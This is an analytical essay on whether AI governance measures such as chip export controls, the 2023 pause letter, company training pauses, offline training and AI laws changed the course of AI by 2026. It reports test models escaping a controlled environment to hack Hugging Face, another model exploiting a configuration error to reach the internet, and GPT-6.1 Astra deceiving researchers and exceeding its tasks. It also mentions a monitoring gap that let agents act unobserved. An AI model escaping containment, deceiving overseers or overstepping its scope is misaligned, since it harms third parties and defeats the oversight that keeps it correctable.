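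There is some evidence that defenders have gained. By mid-2026, new AI models had increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. If maintainers can fix only a few of the flaws reported to them, attackers who find the others can exploit them. Better evidence would be a fall in successful attacks on organisations that had early access to the models, compared with similar organisations that didn't.

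### How far each kind of work favours safety

The table ranks five kinds of work by how well the evidence shows that they help safety more than dangerous capability.

| Rank | Kind of work | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training against known failures that growth doesn't cure, such as sycophancy and jailbreaks | The training itself caused the improvement, which held up on unseen tests |
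| 2 | Giving defenders early access to cyber tools | Defenders find many more flaws, but their lead lasts months and nobody has shown that attacks fell |
| 3 | General training from human feedback | It makes models easier to direct, but also easier to sell |
| 4 | Automating alignment research that people can't check | There is no good test of success, and similar agents can advance capability |
| 5 | Raising scores on safety tests that closely follow capability | Ordinary progress would probably raise them anyway |

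Someone worried mainly about cyber attacks might swap the first two places. Work ranked low can still be important. An AI that could reliably solve alignment would be more valuable than every repair to sycophancy, and supervising systems more capable than people may require research that also makes them more useful. Such work needs stronger evidence to count as differential progress. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that the ability that lets an AI teach chemistry can also help someone do harm, so the answer will always depend partly on who uses the system and for what.

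AI companies could collect some of that evidence now. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research, starting with tests and staff surveys, and adding randomised trials where they have the resources. Suppose a company found that AI had doubled each capability researcher's output but raised each safety researcher's output by only half. It would need a third more safety researchers to keep the old balance between safety and capability research.

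## Which interventions have changed the course of AI

Governments, campaigners and AI companies have tried several times since 2022 to change how AI develops. We can judge each attempt partly by asking whether anybody behaved differently, whether they would have done so anyway, whether the change lasted, and whether the activity moved to another company or country.

The hardest thing to establish is usually what would have happened without the intervention. Historians still argue about this for the abolition of slavery after two centuries, and the oldest of the AI interventions began only in October 2022. Companies also describe their restraint in flattering terms, so the reasons they give are some evidence of what caused it, but not proof.

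### Keeping advanced chips from China

The United States used to restrict technology sales to particular Chinese firms. In October 2022, its Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting the computing hardware behind frontier AI in general, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. The rules cover chips based on their performance and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML.

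Export restrictions changed how sellers and buyers behaved. Nvidia made the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the early rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models. Abiri cites a report that export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter.

China also has much less AI computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Part of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more on data centres.

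Stewart (2026) reported in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The export controls work as intended only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer passes it on through another country, and stop restricted customers from renting the same computing power online. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

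### How far behind Chinese models are

The effect on models is much less clear. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, allows a more recent estimate. The table uses Epoch AI's published scores and defines lag as the time since an American model first scored at least as high.

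| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

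The lag grew from one month to seven during 2025 and then shrank to four, but these changes are weak evidence for or against the controls because the estimates are imprecise. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put its lag anywhere between three and seven months.

The lag in models is surprisingly small given the lag in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the world's yearly additions of computing capacity grow about 2.5 times a year. If both countries' total capacity grows at that rate, the time China needs to reach the present American total is

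12 × ln(72/10) / ln(2.5) ≈ 26 months.

China is about two years behind in computing power but only about half a year behind in models. This may be because much of the American capacity runs existing models for customers, Chinese developers can rent some chips abroad, and followers can save effort by learning from published methods. Whatever the explanation, a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily delay models by the same amount of time.

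The controls may even have encouraged Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Abiri cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. That's possible, but developers short of chips would probably still prefer to have more, and once DeepSeek publishes an efficient method, its American rivals can use it too.

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how fast Chinese AI would have progressed without them. Epoch's average starts in 2023, when the controls were already in force, so it can't be used to compare progress before and after. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but we don't know by how many months.

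*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. In an offline experiment, Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, attack the Firefox browser. It built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

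### Controls on the models themselves

The American government has also tried to control models directly. In January 2025 it published a framework that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model is closed if its developer keeps them private.) According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the next administration rescinded the framework that May, before its main obligations took effect. The framework therefore had little time to change anything.

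A later order had an immediate effect. The government sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody. The order almost certainly caused the shutdown, since Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to keep selling the models. But the shutdown didn't last. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that by November 2026 a newer version, Fable 5.2, was available on all of Anthropic's paid plans.

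### The letter of March 2023

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

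No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started an AI company, xAI, the same year. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early draft of the letter, not to agree to a pause.

Developers kept training new models throughout the year after the letter, but most of them were still catching up with GPT-4, so the top score in Epoch's table barely moved. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and no model beat that until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 at the end of February 2024, almost a year later. The top score can stay flat while training continues at full speed, so it doesn't show that the letter succeeded.

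The letter may have had more effect on public debate. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India, though the emphasis on danger has declined, and the Indian government called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The letter probably helped to make the subject respectable, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI front-page news, and nobody can say how much less attention politicians would have given it without the letter.

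### OpenAI and Anthropic stop some training

Three years later, developers did pause some training, but only for weeks and mostly because of their own accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July 2026 models OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks in its safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives both as reasons for the pause that followed.

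That pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. On 20 September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training again. Later that month, the company abandoned a release planned for October.

| OpenAI's action | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August |
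| September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Product releases, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Shelved release | The launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of a successor | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The August restart date comes from OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*. The length of the September pause comes from the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

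At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities. These measures didn't delay its frontier models for long, since it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

The evidence that accidents caused OpenAI's pauses is fairly strong. The company stopped soon after each accident, gave the accident as the reason, and had a commercial interest in continuing. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Public calls in September for a slower pace may have made a pause easier to defend, but OpenAI made the decision after the model reached the internet. A company that had avoided such accidents, or failed to notice them, might not have paused.

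Work continued at OpenAI's rivals, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, gave as a reason for urgency. He told reporters in August that the world had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What OpenAI did differently afterwards

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. According to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (InfoCom, 2026), the company built a large indexed collection of saved web pages for its models to practise on.

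The change was not an obvious next step. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer had complained in September that people kept telling him to disconnect the models. He explained that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and alter the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety benefits of cutting data centres off from the internet were worth the trouble for a company acting alone, because research teams would practically have to move into the buildings. OpenAI found a way to keep the models offline without moving the researchers.

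OpenAI might have adopted its new policy anyway. InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the policy, so both companies were responding to the same kind of danger. But OpenAI's accidents and pause probably made the change happen sooner.

The pause also gave OpenAI time to attack its own defences. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI alerted them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The new version protects anyone who installs it, whatever happens to OpenAI.

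Other improvements are harder to confirm. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

The offline rule may not be permanent. OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe which safeguards would qualify. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, also proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use,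 as a future goal.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

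OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it would otherwise have launched the earlier model in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra. On one test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for speeding up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

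The wait would still have been worthwhile if GPT-6.2 Astra were much better behaved. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that it is, complaining in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model often does more than its user asked for and seems "pretty misaligned". This resembles the fault for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it's one commentator's impression, and outsiders can't compare the two models because only one is public.

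### What 25 days can show on a graph

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Since September 2024, the highest score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so 25 days at that rate is worth

14 × 25 / 365 ≈ 1 point.

That is the most the index could have lost if every developer had stopped all progress for both periods. Most developers didn't pause at all, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only part of their work. Epoch's 90% range for a single recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is nearly six points wide. Epoch's figures for GPT-6 Astra also differ by three points, or about eleven weeks of ordinary progress. Lee gives it 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169.

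New records also come at irregular intervals. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the time from one record to the next ranged from 16 to 104 days and averaged 53, so a delay of three or four weeks would be hard to notice.

The next record after GPT-6 Astra was unusually high. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release, five points above GPT-6 Astra, while the trend predicted a rise of about 2.6 points over the 67 days between the two releases. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. It is also very weak evidence about the effect of OpenAI's pauses, because a different company made Fable 5.2 and may have done much of the training before the pauses. If they slowed OpenAI's research, the effect would appear in its later models, where it would be hard to separate from everything else that changed in the meantime.

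Another measure seems to show the opposite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than the benchmarks behind the forecasts. That would be true with or without a pause, so the slower growth need not be an effect of the two pauses that fell within those months.

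The index doesn't measure danger or usefulness either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on the index. A pause could make AI considerably safer without changing the index.

A pause would have to be much longer or cover many more developers for its effect on the frontier to be detectable. A six-month pause by every developer would have an effect of about seven points, which would probably be noticeable. Alternatively, OpenAI could publish how far its internal projects had progressed before and after each pause, compared with its earlier plans.

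### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Laws could sustain good practice for longer than a company's own promises would. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules until August 2026.

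California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise certain concerns. New York passed a similar law, but its duties don't begin until January 2027, so for now it can affect only how companies prepare. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 deals with employers whose use of AI discriminates against workers, so it has little to do with how companies train frontier models.

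Companies were already doing much of what these laws require. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, before California's requirement took effect and when most such measures were voluntary. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, helped shape the laws. A simple count of frameworks would therefore overstate the laws' effect, because it would include frameworks that helped bring the laws about.

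The laws may do more to stop companies from abandoning their frameworks, but even that protection is limited. California lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. The California law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it didn't prevent the change.

The AI Act's penalties are much larger than California's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI is raising money. Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose AI can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. Companies are unlikely to leave either market to avoid writing reports, though one might withhold a model from Europe if it expected a large fine.

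Researchers could get good evidence of compliance by comparing what companies write with what they do. They could check whether companies ran the promised tests before a release and whether they reported incidents that outsiders later discovered. California's framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so researchers could also compare companies just above and just below that line. With so few frontier developers, such a comparison would be suggestive at best.

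Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These laws are meant to produce this sort of openness, but the attack was already public, and the company had other reasons to come forward, including its reputation and the risk that its victims would find out themselves.

### Timing, practice and who leads

These attempts have had different kinds of effect, and achieving one kind doesn't imply achieving another. The clearest effects are on developers' practices. OpenAI trains its frontier models offline, Chinese developers learned to work with weaker chips, and large developers in California have a legal duty to follow published safety frameworks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

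Effects on timing are smaller or less certain. OpenAI's pauses delayed some of its own work by weeks, and the chip controls may have delayed Chinese models by months. There is no sign that either has delayed the global frontier.

OpenAI might have lost the lead even without the pauses, since the lead on Epoch's index had already changed hands five times between September 2024 and June 2026, when there were no such pauses. Google released strong Gemini 4 models in the autumn, and Fable 5.2 then moved to the top of both Epoch's index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The chip controls are more likely to have affected who leads. They probably helped American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones, though the American companies would have had more money and chips anyway.

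None of these effects measures the far future, and nobody can observe a small change in the chance of a catastrophe that may happen only once.

Suppose the pauses delayed all advanced AI by 25 days, which is a generous assumption. If the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from other sources is 0.1% a year, then under the delay condition the delay was worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by about 0.006 percentage points. The extra security work could easily have achieved that reduction or none at all, and we could not tell which from any index of capabilities.

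The table separates how well each change is documented from how long it's likely to last.

| Case | Observed change | Strength of the causal evidence | Likely persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls and computing power | China received about 10% of AI computing power since 2022, against 72% for the United States | Moderate: the controls limited sales, but American spending explains part of the gap | Years, if governments enforce the controls and Chinese chips remain worse |
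| Chip controls and Chinese models | A lag of roughly three to seven months in mid-2026 | Weak: there is no comparable measurement from before the controls | Uncertain, since trained models can spread freely |
| Licence letter to Anthropic | Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable for all users | Strong: the company had no other evident reason | Short: a newer Fable was on general sale by November 2026 |
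| Open letter of March 2023 | No pause by a leading developer, and probably more public concern | Strong that the requested pause failed to happen, weak for any effect on public debate | Some for the debate, none for the pause |
| Training pauses of 2026 | Weeks of delay to some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work | Fairly strong that accidents caused OpenAI's pauses, weak for any effect on the frontier | Short: OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
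| Offline training at OpenAI | Frontier models practise on saved web pages | Moderate: the accidents prompted it, but Anthropic was moving the same way | Months or years, because OpenAI can reverse it |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers waited about two to seven weeks for a better Astra | Strong that test results stopped the release, weak that its successor is safer | Short: GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November |
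| EU and California laws | Legal duties to manage risks and report serious incidents | Weak for behaviour, because many companies had frameworks already | Potentially long, if regulators enforce the laws |
| New York law | Preparation at most | None yet: its duties begin in January 2027 | Too early to judge |
| Illinois employment law | New duties for employers that use AI | None for frontier development | Potentially long, but only in the workplace |
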